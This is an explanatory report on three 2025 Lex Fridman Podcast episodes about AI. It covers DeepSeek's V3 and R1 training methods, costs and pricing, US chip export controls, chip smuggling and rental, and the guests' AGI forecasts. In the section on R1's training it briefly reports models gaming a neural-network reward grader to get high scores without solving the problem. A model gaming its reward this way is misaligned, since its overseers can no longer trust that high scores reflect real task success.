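# AI on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2025: DeepSeek, Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis

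## The episodes, the guests and the DeepSeek models

The Lex Fridman Podcast is an American interview show. Its host, the computer scientist Lex Fridman, started it in 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, and it has since expanded to politics, history, physics and sport. Three of its 2025 episodes were long conversations mainly about AI. *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* came out in February, two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Fridman asked a chip analyst, Dylan Patel, and an AI researcher, Nathan Lambert, how DeepSeek had done it and what it meant for American efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. In June, Fridman interviewed Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. That episode has chapters on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that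 matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI destroys civilisation. Both topics come up again in the July episode, *Demis Hassabis*, an interview with the head of Google's AI laboratory.

| Episode | Date (2025) | Length | Guest and job | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #459 | 3 February | over 5 hours | Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis | Sells research on chips and data centres |
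| #459 | 3 February | over 5 hours | Nathan Lambert, research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI | Works for a nonprofit that releases open models; writes the blog Interconnects |
| #471 | 5 June | over 2 hours | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet | Google sells AI models and rents out computing power |
| #475 | 23 July | over 2 hours 25 minutes | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | Builds Google's Gemini models; also runs the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs |

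Several other guests that year touched on AI or China: the programmers ThePrimeagen and David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), the mathematician Terence Tao, the historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom and the economist Keyu Jin.

### What the interviews can establish

Fridman is a friendly interviewer. In the *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* he introduces the conversation as "truly an honor and a pleasure", and in the *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* he tells his guest "you're humble, you're kind". He does raise awkward subjects, but he rarely presses guests once they have answered. He reminds Pichai of the articles calling him the wrong person to lead Google, and he asks Patel whether the Chinese government is subsidising DeepSeek.

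Long interviews like these are good evidence of what guests believe, or at least of what they will say in public, and they let listeners follow the guests' reasoning. They are much weaker evidence for numbers, because guests often quote figures from memory and a wrong one can easily go uncorrected. The DeepSeek episode has an advantage because its guests were two specialists who corrected each other. When Patel said that nobody knows why training runs suddenly go wrong, Lambert objected that sometimes people do, and described a run at his own institute that went wrong on text from an internet forum whose members post long strings of the letter M. Pichai and Hassabis had no second specialist with them to correct them, and each was talking about products that his own firm sells.

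Patel was also selling analysis of DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, three days before the episode, with the sections on profit margins and export controls behind a paywall. The show itself takes advertising from the AI industry. Sponsors of the DeepSeek episode included GitHub, which sells an AI coding tool, and Invideo, which sells an AI video generator.

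Fridman has given two descriptions of the show's purpose that don't quite agree. He opened the DeepSeek episode by promising to cut through the hype. Four months later he suggested to Pichai that AI might take over the information-gathering side of podcasts, and that people would still enjoy hearing humans struggle with the material. The site warns that the *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters* may have errors, and when Patel stumbles over the name of DeepSeek's founder, it appears as "Lian Chingfeng". The founder is Liang Wenfeng, a co-author of DeepSeek's paper in *Nature*, as Jacobs notes in *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*.

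### How DeepSeek built V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading and had bought 10,000 Nvidia GPUs by 2021. According to Patel and colleagues, the fund spun DeepSeek off in May 2023 and still shares staff and machines with it. GPUs are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and the processing power they supply is usually called "compute". AI companies need compute for training, which builds a model once, and for inference, which runs the finished model every time somebody uses it.

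DeepSeek released the language model V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Lambert explained to Fridman that both began with pre-training, in which a model reads an enormous amount of text, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens. This produces a base model, which will continue a sentence but is awkward to talk to. V3 and R1 differ in the next stage, post-training.

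DeepSeek used mostly familiar methods for V3. In instruction tuning, engineers train the model on example questions with well-presented answers. In preference tuning, people or other AI systems compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. R1's abilities come from a newer method, reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each final answer against the known solution or, for code, runs tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

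*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, gives the details. DeepSeek's researchers started from the V3 base model and skipped instruction tuning altogether, to see what reinforcement learning would do alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Each answer i earned a reward r_i for being correct and for keeping to a set format, and the researchers turned the rewards into a relative score:

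A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve are wrong and get 0. The right ones then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the right ones and less likely to give answers like the wrong ones. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Only the final answer is graded, not the reasoning that leads to it. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network to grade these problems, because models under heavy training tend to find ways to get high scores from it without solving the problem.

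During training, the experimental model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and reached 86.7% when the researchers pooled several attempts at each problem. Its answers grew longer, with more checking and backtracking, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this in R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with a bonus for sticking to one language. It then tuned the model on a wider range of material, including ordinary writing, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The researchers did need a neural network to judge answers in this final round, but they used it only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer use led to the gaming they had feared.

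R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. V3 starts answering immediately and writes tens to hundreds of tokens. Lambert showed Fridman a case in which R1 worked for 157 seconds before answering. DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, let users read the whole chain of thought, and Lambert thought this was part of the reason R1 was popular outside the field.

Both models have open weights, so anyone can download the learned numbers that make up the model and run it on their own machines. R1 has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use and lets other developers train new models on R1's output. Lambert distinguished open weights from open source. His institute reserves the second term for models whose makers also publish the training data and code, which DeepSeek did not. Without the data, a copy would cost far more to make than the original. Open weights do let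 people use R1 without sending data to China, as DeepSeek's app does, because they can run it on a computer with no internet connection.

### Saving compute and memory

Patel attributes most of the models' efficiency to two design choices. One is the mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter (a learned number) helps produce every token. DeepSeek divided most of its model into many small sub-networks, called experts, and added a router that picks a few of them for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion, or 5.5%, are active for each token. Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 uses all of its 405 billion, so by this crude measure V3 does about a tenth of the work per token, yet it has more room to store what it has learned.

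DeepSeek took this existing idea unusually far. Patel compared its eight active experts out of 256 with two out of eight in Mixtral, a well-known French model. With so many experts, the router may send most tokens to only a few, leaving the GPUs that hold the rest idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, which somewhat conflicts with the aim of predicting text well. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias in the router's choice, lowering it after any step in which that expert received too many tokens and raising it when it received too few.

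The other choice, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. To produce a new token, a language model uses all the earlier ones, and it stores numbers called keys and values for each of them to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's method compresses each token's keys and values into a single much shorter list, stores that list with a little information about position, and expands it when needed. Lambert put the saving at 80 to 90% of the memory that attention uses, and Patel and colleagues put it at about 93%. Patel added that these figures compare DeepSeek with the original form of attention, and that competitors had already adopted more efficient forms. The saving still matters a great deal for a reasoning model, whose chain of thought can run to tens of thousands of tokens, because one machine can serve more users when each takes up less memory.

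### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek's widely reported figure of $5.576 million for training V3 is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The training ran on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made for China under US export rules. When DeepSeek published its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it added the same calculation for R1, which had used 512 H800s.

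| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Patel told the Lex Fridman Podcast that the V3 figure covered only pre-training. It also includes $248,000 for later training stages, as the table shows, but this doesn't affect his main point that the final training run is a small part of a model's cost. DeepSeek's V3 report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs from the figure. Lambert's rule of thumb was that experiments alone for a notable new model take two to four times the compute of the full training run. For V3, that would add $11 million to $22 million, bringing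 the total to between $17 million and $28 million, excluding salaries.

Comparing the famous figure with the billions that American companies spend each year is close to meaningless, because those billions include research, wages, and the cost of serving users. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of another final run. Patel and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, at tens of millions of dollars, and Patel put OpenAI's older GPT-4 at a couple of hundred million. V3 was much cheaper than either, but it also came later, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about fourfold every year. DeepSeek was therefore ahead of the trend by less than the headlines suggested.

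Patel believed DeepSeek had close to 50,000 GPUs, while the V3 report describes training on about 2,000. Both figures can be true, because a company can train a model on a fraction of its GPUs. Patel pointed out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a year when it bought more than 400,000. heise online's *DeepSeek* breaks the SemiAnalysis estimate down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s (a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China after a later round of US rules), plus 10,000 older A100s. Patel and colleagues valued the servers at about $1.6 billion. TechSpot mistakenly reported that sum as the true cost behind the $5.576 million, but it covers the whole stock of machines, which the hedge fund also uses for trading.

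The estimate relies on SemiAnalysis's word, and the firm refers readers who want more detail to another of its products. Liang has confirmed only the A100s. Patel said that some of DeepSeek's H100s had been smuggled in, but Sherwood News reported no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained any that way.

Later evidence has weakened one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. The original R1 paper gave no figure for compute, and Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek left it out deliberately because it would show that the company had more GPUs than its account suggested. DeepSeek eventually published a figure of 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 took, on a quarter as many chips. That amount of compute doesn't require a hidden cluster. The figure leaves out failed attempts and the preparatory work on A100s with a smaller model, so R1 surely cost more than $294,000 to develop.

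Later evidence is more about which chips DeepSeek used than how many. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* examined the published weights of Chinese models for numerical traces of the hardware that produced them. DeepSeek's earlier model matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. This is consistent with both the company's account and Patel's. DeepSeek's 2026 models matched the newer Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* relays a claim from unnamed sources that DeepSeek obtained several thousand Blackwell chips.

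OpenAI raised a different doubt about the cost, saying it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had borne part of the real expense. Lambert said this practice, known as distillation, was standard in the industry, and Patel thought DeepSeek's efficiency was remarkable either way. DeepSeek later told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included whatever AI-written text was already on the web. One of those referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying. But he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work suggested DeepSeek had not needed to copy.

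### Why R1 was so cheap to use

The gap in price was more startling than the gap in training cost. OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from o1, its reasoning model, while DeepSeek charged about $2 for R1. Fridman gave the ratio as 27, which implies that R1's price was about $2.20 before rounding.

Patel's explanation began with OpenAI's gross margin on inference, which he put above 75%. At exactly 75%, $15 of the $60 price would cover the cost of running the model and $45 would be margin. Removing that margin would shrink the 27-fold price gap to nearly sevenfold. At 80%, the remaining gap would be a little over fivefold. The result depends on the margin, which OpenAI had not published.

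For the rest, Patel looked at American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, which had downloaded DeepSeek's models and were selling access to them. They charged five to seven times what DeepSeek did and were making money, though not a lot. He concluded that DeepSeek was simply very good, and named latent attention and the mixture of experts among the reasons. But the American companies were running the same model, so these features alone cannot explain why DeepSeek could sell it for less. The software for running the model efficiently could explain it, since DeepSeek had not released that software, as Lambert noted. He said most of the outside services barely worked at that point, and they may have needed time to catch up.

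Alternatively, DeepSeek may have been selling at little or no profit. Patel leaned toward this explanation, and in *DeepSeek Debates* he and his colleagues wrote that the company was probably serving users at cost to win market share. He doubted that the Chinese government was paying for it, since the hedge fund could afford to. Many people also could not buy at that price, because DeepSeek had stopped taking registrations for lack of GPUs, and existing users might get fewer than five tokens a second.

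The comparison with o1 also makes R1's low price look more unusual than it was. Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, and Patel and colleagues thought it was about as good. They doubted that Google was selling it at cost. If they were right, o1 was unusually expensive, and R1's price was low but not unprecedented.

### The fall in Nvidia's shares

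On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares dropped by nearly 17%, according to a CNBC report cited in *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). TechSpot put the loss at $600 billion, a record for a single day. Investors reasoned, plausibly, that Nvidia's biggest customers were spending heavily on GPUs and might spend less if good models needed fewer of them. Lambert accepted this reasoning, but also thought that alarm had built up over a weekend, when nobody could trade.

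Lambert, who described himself and Patel as "NVIDIA bulls", replied with Patel that cheaper AI would raise the demand for chips. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when it becomes more efficient to use. But if the compute needed for a task falls to a tenth, total demand rises only if people run more than ten times as many tasks. Patel said that the price of output at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had fallen about 1,200-fold in roughly three years while the industry bought ever more GPUs, and that R1 was on that trend line rather than below it.

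Patel's newer evidence was weaker. The price of renting H100s from Amazon had risen since V3 came out, and H200s, which suit R1 better because they have more memory, were nearly sold out. Lambert had just struggled to find 16 or 32 H100s for a demonstration. A few weeks of scarcity could equally have come from a rush to try a famous new model. Patel was more guarded in print than on air. *DeepSeek Debates* calls the Jevons paradox "overhyped", though closer to reality than the idea that the world had built too many data centres.

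## Chip export controls and US–China competition

DeepSeek's success led many people to ask whether American export controls had failed. These rules, in force since October 2022, limit which AI chips and chip-making tools companies may sell to China. In late January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the controls were working, and Fridman used it to open the subject with Patel and Lambert.

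In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Fridman's summary gave only 2026. Amodei wrote that American companies would certainly have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and he thought China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't have them, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves for a while, and might keep their lead because AI can help build better AI.

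Amodei did not consider DeepSeek a failure of the controls, because they were not designed to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. He also did not think cheaper training made chips less important, since companies spend the savings on building better models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but Amodei denied that the controls were a way to avoid competition. He called well-enforced controls the only thing that can stop China from getting millions of chips. That is true only if China can't make the chips itself, an issue he addresses in a footnote to his essay.

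### Three properties of a chip

Patel described AI chips by three properties: processing power (arithmetic operations per second), memory size and read speed, and the speed of their links to other chips. The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and link speed, as Gregory Allen also explained in *Written Testimony* to a US House committee. Nvidia kept the H100's processing power, slowed the links and sold the result to China as the H800. In October 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and limited processing power alone, which ruled out the H800. Nvidia then built the H20, which had fast links but much less processing power. Neither version of the rule limited memory.

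| Chip | Operations per second | Links | Memory | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Full | Full speed | Standard | Barred from its release |
| H800 | Same as H100 | Slower | Same as H100 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | About 15% of H100, by Nvidia's specifications | Full speed | More, and faster | Allowed, except for three months in 2025 |
| H200 | About the same as H100 | Full speed | More, and faster | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

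The H20's memory matters because a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips must reread the whole store of keys and values. So memory limits how fast the model writes, while processing power limits how fast it reads a long prompt, which it can do all at once. Patel put the cost of a server with eight H100s at about $16 an hour. That comes to 25 cents an hour per user if its memory has room for 64 users, but a dollar if long chains of thought leave room for only 16. The H20 is therefore good for running reasoning models but poor for pre-training.

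Patel said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024 and had just cancelled orders for about two million more. He took the cancellations as a sign that Nvidia expected a ban, which Amodei wanted.

### A bet on the next ten years

Fridman asked whether the controls were a useful way to manage the balance of power. Patel said that if AI does not change society greatly within five to ten years, the controls guarantee that China wins in the long run. Lambert explained that Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, lose Chinese sales, and with them some of the money that pays for the next generation of chips. Meanwhile, China invests heavily in its own industry until it can make more chips than the rest of the world, and sells them everywhere, perhaps with subsidies. If AI does transform society in time, the country with more compute gains an advantage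 that compounds. Patel believed this transformation would come in time, so by his own reasoning the controls made sense.

He also expected very capable AI to be too expensive to use widely at first, because difficult tasks would cost thousands of dollars or more in GPU time and there would be too few chips and power stations. The social effects would then come some years after the capabilities, which would give China more time to build factories.

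Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) makes the stronger objection that the controls may already be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use compute efficiently. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies, and that its engineers were simply very talented. Patel's account supports Brookings on one point, since DeepSeek had to write unusual low-level software to cope with the H800's slow links, while American companies with H100s did not. But mixture of experts and latent attention save money on any chip, so DeepSeek had reason to develop them with or without the controls.

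### Running AI and training it

Both guests thought the controls mattered more for inference than for training. Lambert thought China would very likely be able to train AI models, since a skilled team had just reached the frontier with 2,000 GPUs. Serving something like ChatGPT to the public might take 100,000. Patel said that training a model does "effectively nothing" by itself, and that the economic and military gains come from using it. Reasoning models cost more to use. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $20 a puzzle when it sampled six answers to each, according to the ARC Prize, which runs the test. Sampling 1,024 answers to each used about 172 times as much compute.

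This aim is more modest than Amodei's and doesn't require agreement about what AGI is, and Lambert thought it easier to achieve. But the rules then in force were badly suited to it. They forced Nvidia to cut the H20's processing power, which matters most for training, but let the company give it more memory than the H100. If the advantage lies in inference, selling China a million H20s a year made little sense, and Amodei's call for a ban was consistent with that view.

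Chip controls could also hold back China's economy much more than its military, even though the military was Amodei's main worry. Patel, explaining Amodei's fear, said that China's armed forces might adopt AI faster than America's, as they had with drones, because the government could direct resources to them. In a compute shortage, the government could use the same power to keep the military supplied with chips while ordinary users waited.

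### China's own chips

Patel did not think the United States had a clear lead in talent, and he thought China was well ahead in electricity and heavy industry. He said some Chinese aluminium plants already use gigawatts of power, while OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre would use about two gigawatts when finished. China could build the world's largest data centre, and build it faster, if it had access to the chips.

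Making the chips is harder. Patel recalled that Huawei's Ascend 910 did very well on an industry benchmark in 2020. The first Trump administration then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and switching to Chinese factories set the company back several years. The United States also restricts the machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Patel thought this had slowed China's progress on those chips but sped up its work on simpler ones, because Chinese companies feared losing access to the chips in cars and keyboards too. He put Chinese chip subsidies at about $200 billion a year, compared with roughly $50 billion over six years from the American CHIPS Act. Some of his figures were imprecise. For example, he valued a new Chinese AI subsidy of a trillion yuan at roughly $160 billion, but it was worth about $138 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

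*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips dominated the Chinese market by August 2026. This is weaker evidence against the guests' views than it sounds, because Nvidia could hardly sell its best chips there. Chinese manufacturers could win most of the market without matching Nvidia in quality or making enough chips to meet demand.

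### TSMC and Taiwan

When Fridman asked whether the controls might push China into military action against Taiwan, Patel called this "the big risk". Taiwan's TSMC makes chips that other companies design. A leading-edge factory costs $30 billion to $40 billion, and few companies sell enough chips to pay for one, so Nvidia, AMD and even Intel order from TSMC. Patel estimated that bringing the whole industry to the United States would take a decade and a trillion dollars. A country without access to TSMC's best chips loses less if the factories stop, and Patel feared that China might decide that nobody should have them.

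The guests answered that China would suffer from a war too. Lambert pointed to its dependence on exports, and Patel expected the United States to close the Strait of Malacca and cut off China's raw materials. These are reasons for China to avoid a war, but they don't show that the controls leave the risk of one unchanged. Patel also admitted that he was "not quite a geopolitical person".

He also argued that the world is most peaceful when one power dominates it, as Rome did the Mediterranean, so an American lead in AI might preserve peace. He called this an objective fact, but it leaves out the wars Rome fought to become dominant. He said that empires do not fall gracefully. On that view, a failed attempt to hold China back would be dangerous, and his argument for peace depends on the attempt succeeding.

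In November 2026 Trump was expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, amid what ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) called a fragile trade truce. This is only weak evidence against the worst outcome, because by then Washington had relaxed the controls that Patel thought might provoke China.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Controls can work only if they keep enough chips out. Patel estimated that Nvidia made four or five million GPUs in 2024. He thought that, besides the million legal H20s, 200,000 to 300,000 others had reached China through Singapore, Malaysia, the United States and elsewhere. That is only 4% to 7.5% of the total, but if the diverted chips were H100s, they had about 1.3 to 2 times as much processing power on paper as all the H20s combined.

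He had seen a photograph of a man checking in for a first-class flight from San Francisco to China with a GPU server. The server cost about $240,000 and would sell for $300,000 in China, so the markup easily covered the ticket. Lambert thought smuggling would become too conspicuous somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion, and Patel agreed that nobody could smuggle $10 billion of GPUs. Amodei made much the same argument. Yet Patel's own estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 GPUs comes close to that limit. Such servers usually hold eight GPUs, at about $30,000 each, so that many would be worth $6 billion to $9 billion. Either his estimate was too high or large-scale smuggling is easier to hide than all three thought.

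Chinese companies probably got more GPUs by renting them, which was legal, than by smuggling them. Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had more than 500,000 GPUs, mostly rented from other companies around the world, and he believed it was Oracle's biggest GPU customer. ByteDance used them mainly to recommend videos, but Chinese companies can train models just as well on GPUs abroad, in Malaysia for example, as on GPUs in China.

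Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. By November 2026 it was also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, ABC News reported. The Commerce Department had been investigating since 2024. The traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's 2026 models also suggest that the controls had gaps, though the traces would look the same whether DeepSeek smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

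### Training on OpenAI's outputs

Chip controls don't stop a company from training on a rival's outputs, which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. Patel said Chinese companies could very easily use American models over the internet.

Both guests doubted OpenAI's motives more than its factual claims. Lambert thought the company was trying to shift the narrative to protect itself. Its terms of service forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build a competitor, but he said nobody has settled what counts as a competitor. The terms also bind only the customer, so they don't cover someone else who trains on outputs the customer posted online. Patel asked why training on OpenAI's text should be unethical when OpenAI had trained on text from the internet.

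He also warned against the popular practice of citing a model that calls itself ChatGPT as evidence, because the model may have learned to do so from the many ChatGPT answers on the web. Lambert's institute had seen this in its own models. But it also deliberately used OpenAI's outputs for research, so he had some stake in defending that use.

Anthropic has since made distillation part of its case for controls. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, it calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation. That may be right, but it makes the controls hard to judge by their results, because Anthropic could treat a wide gap between American and Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and still attribute a narrow one to Chinese companies finding ways around them.

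### What happened to the rules

Patel was right about the H20. The Trump administration halted its export to China in April 2025, two months after the episode, but reversed the decision three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

Patel expected Trump to keep and perhaps strengthen the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. The rule would have set up licensing tiers for the whole world and limited how many GPUs Chinese companies could rent abroad. Patel complained that it stopped even allies such as Portugal from buying GPUs freely. Instead, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

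The regulation that rescinded it also revived one of its aims. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from getting around the controls through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies compute equivalent to more than about 760 H100s. They also need one for most chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Patel had described ByteDance's rentals as a route the government had just closed, but in practice it stayed open for most of the next two years.

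Policy on direct sales, by contrast, loosened. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January 2026 the government began considering licences case by case. By the guests' reasoning, this was a bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has the H100's processing power and more memory.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries of H200s were still negligible in July 2026. The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October. But Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).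 On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s to China and gave no reason. By late 2026 China was turning away some compute that its companies wanted, although the case for controls assumes that it will take all it can get.

### The gap between models in 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, compared with 64 days for Kimi on the day its weights came out.

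Other measurements are less favourable to the open models. Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide to general ability, because developers cannot train on their questions. The paper also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, whereas Raschka's figures for R1 and Kimi suggest that it has narrowed since then.

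In a passage from his 2026 predictions quoted by 4o4-ai, Lambert was surprised that the best closed models had not pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their makers had. In 2025 he thought export controls would limit how much AI China could run more than how well it could train, which would make this less surprising. These indexes can't test that view because they measure model quality, not how many people or machines can use the models. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert rejects the simple story that China is sure to catch up and says the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability.

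## What the guests meant by AGI and when they expected it

The case for export controls depends on powerful AI arriving soon, so Fridman pressed Patel and Lambert for the date of a "nuclear weapon moment", when AI changes the balance of power between countries. He guessed that it would come after 2030, and Lambert agreed. Patel asked for a definition, because he thought that in some ways the moment had almost come already. Pichai and Hassabis discussed timing that summer, but the five speakers meant different things by AGI.

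| Speaker | What counts as AGI | Expected date | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | Loosely, any good language model; more strictly, AI that works independently on tasks unlike its training data | Loose version already here; strict version in 2030 or a little after | Low; gives a year only when pushed |
| Patel | Abilities that somebody could call AGI if they could afford to run them for long enough | 2027 or 2028, with wide use later | Gives no probability |
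| Fridman | AI that gives a country a decisive military or geopolitical advantage | After 2030 | "Probably" |
| Pichai | No definition of his own; Fridman suggested expert human level in many of the main fields | Slightly after 2030 | Tentative about the date, sure that progress by 2030 will be dramatic |
| Hassabis | All the cognitive functions of the human brain, without gaps, including invention | By 2030 | About 50% |

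### The reasons behind the dates

Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he already considered language models a general intelligence because they are useful in so many areas. The AI companies were working towards a further step, models that carry out tasks on their own in the background. To estimate when that would arrive, he started from the "two years" that the heads of AI companies had been predicting for a while. He took them seriously, especially Amodei, but added a few years because they had different incentives. A weakness of this method is that its estimate will stay at about five years for as long as the company heads keep predicting two.

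As evidence that the moment had nearly come, Patel said that people in India and Pakistan had received AI-generated calls at election time and believed they were talking to a politician, and that Washington was restricting GPU sales even to allies. Fridman replied that the restrictions show only how nervous the American military is. Lambert cited research suggesting that language models had not made misinformation much worse, because spreading it is harder than writing it. He allowed that voice calls might be harder to measure.

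Patel then predicted that abilities somebody could call AGI would arrive in 2027 or 2028, but he expected wide use to come later because of their cost. He recalled that in 2023 people expected GPT-4 to upend web search, when it was physically impossible to run even the older GPT-3 on every Google query. By Patel's own figures, though, the delay might be short. The price of GPT-3-level output had fallen 1,200-fold in three years. If the price of tasks using the new abilities fell as fast, one that cost $100,000 in 2028 would cost about $83 in 2031.

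Fridman was cautious because of robotics. In Ukraine, drones with human pilots still far outperformed autonomous ones, and he couldn't imagine large swarms of military robots before 2030. But he also worried about AI that finds weaknesses in software and shuts down a power grid. Such an attack wouldn't require robots, so his date may be too late for his own definition.

Pichai said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the industry was in a phase of "artificial jagged intelligence", a term he thought the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy might have coined. Jagged systems do some hard things well but fail at some easy ones, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". He saw glimpses of AGI in a driverless Waymo car making its way through a San Francisco crowd, and in a Google assistant that used a camera to tell its user that a "skinny building" was a street light. But because of the failures, he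 thought AGI was still a long way off. He recalled that DeepMind had talked in 2010 of reaching it in twenty years, and he thought it would take slightly longer. He also said the label hardly mattered, because progress by 2030 would be dramatic whatever people called it. He gave no measure of "dramatic", so that forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

Fridman described Hassabis's estimate as AGI by 2030, but Hassabis said he meant about a 50% chance by then. He called his standard for AGI "quite a high bar". He argued that the brain is roughly a general-purpose computer and that modern civilisation shows how much it can do. To match it, he said, a system must be consistently good across the board and able to invent.

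### How much the forecasts disagree

A model that can prove a hard theorem but miscounts the letters in a word would be AGI by Lambert's looser definition, as were the models of 2025. Pichai would call it jagged. Hassabis would reject it because he would look for exactly that kind of flaw. Fridman's moment has little to do with either skill, so software that could direct a drone swarm would count even if it couldn't write a decent letter.

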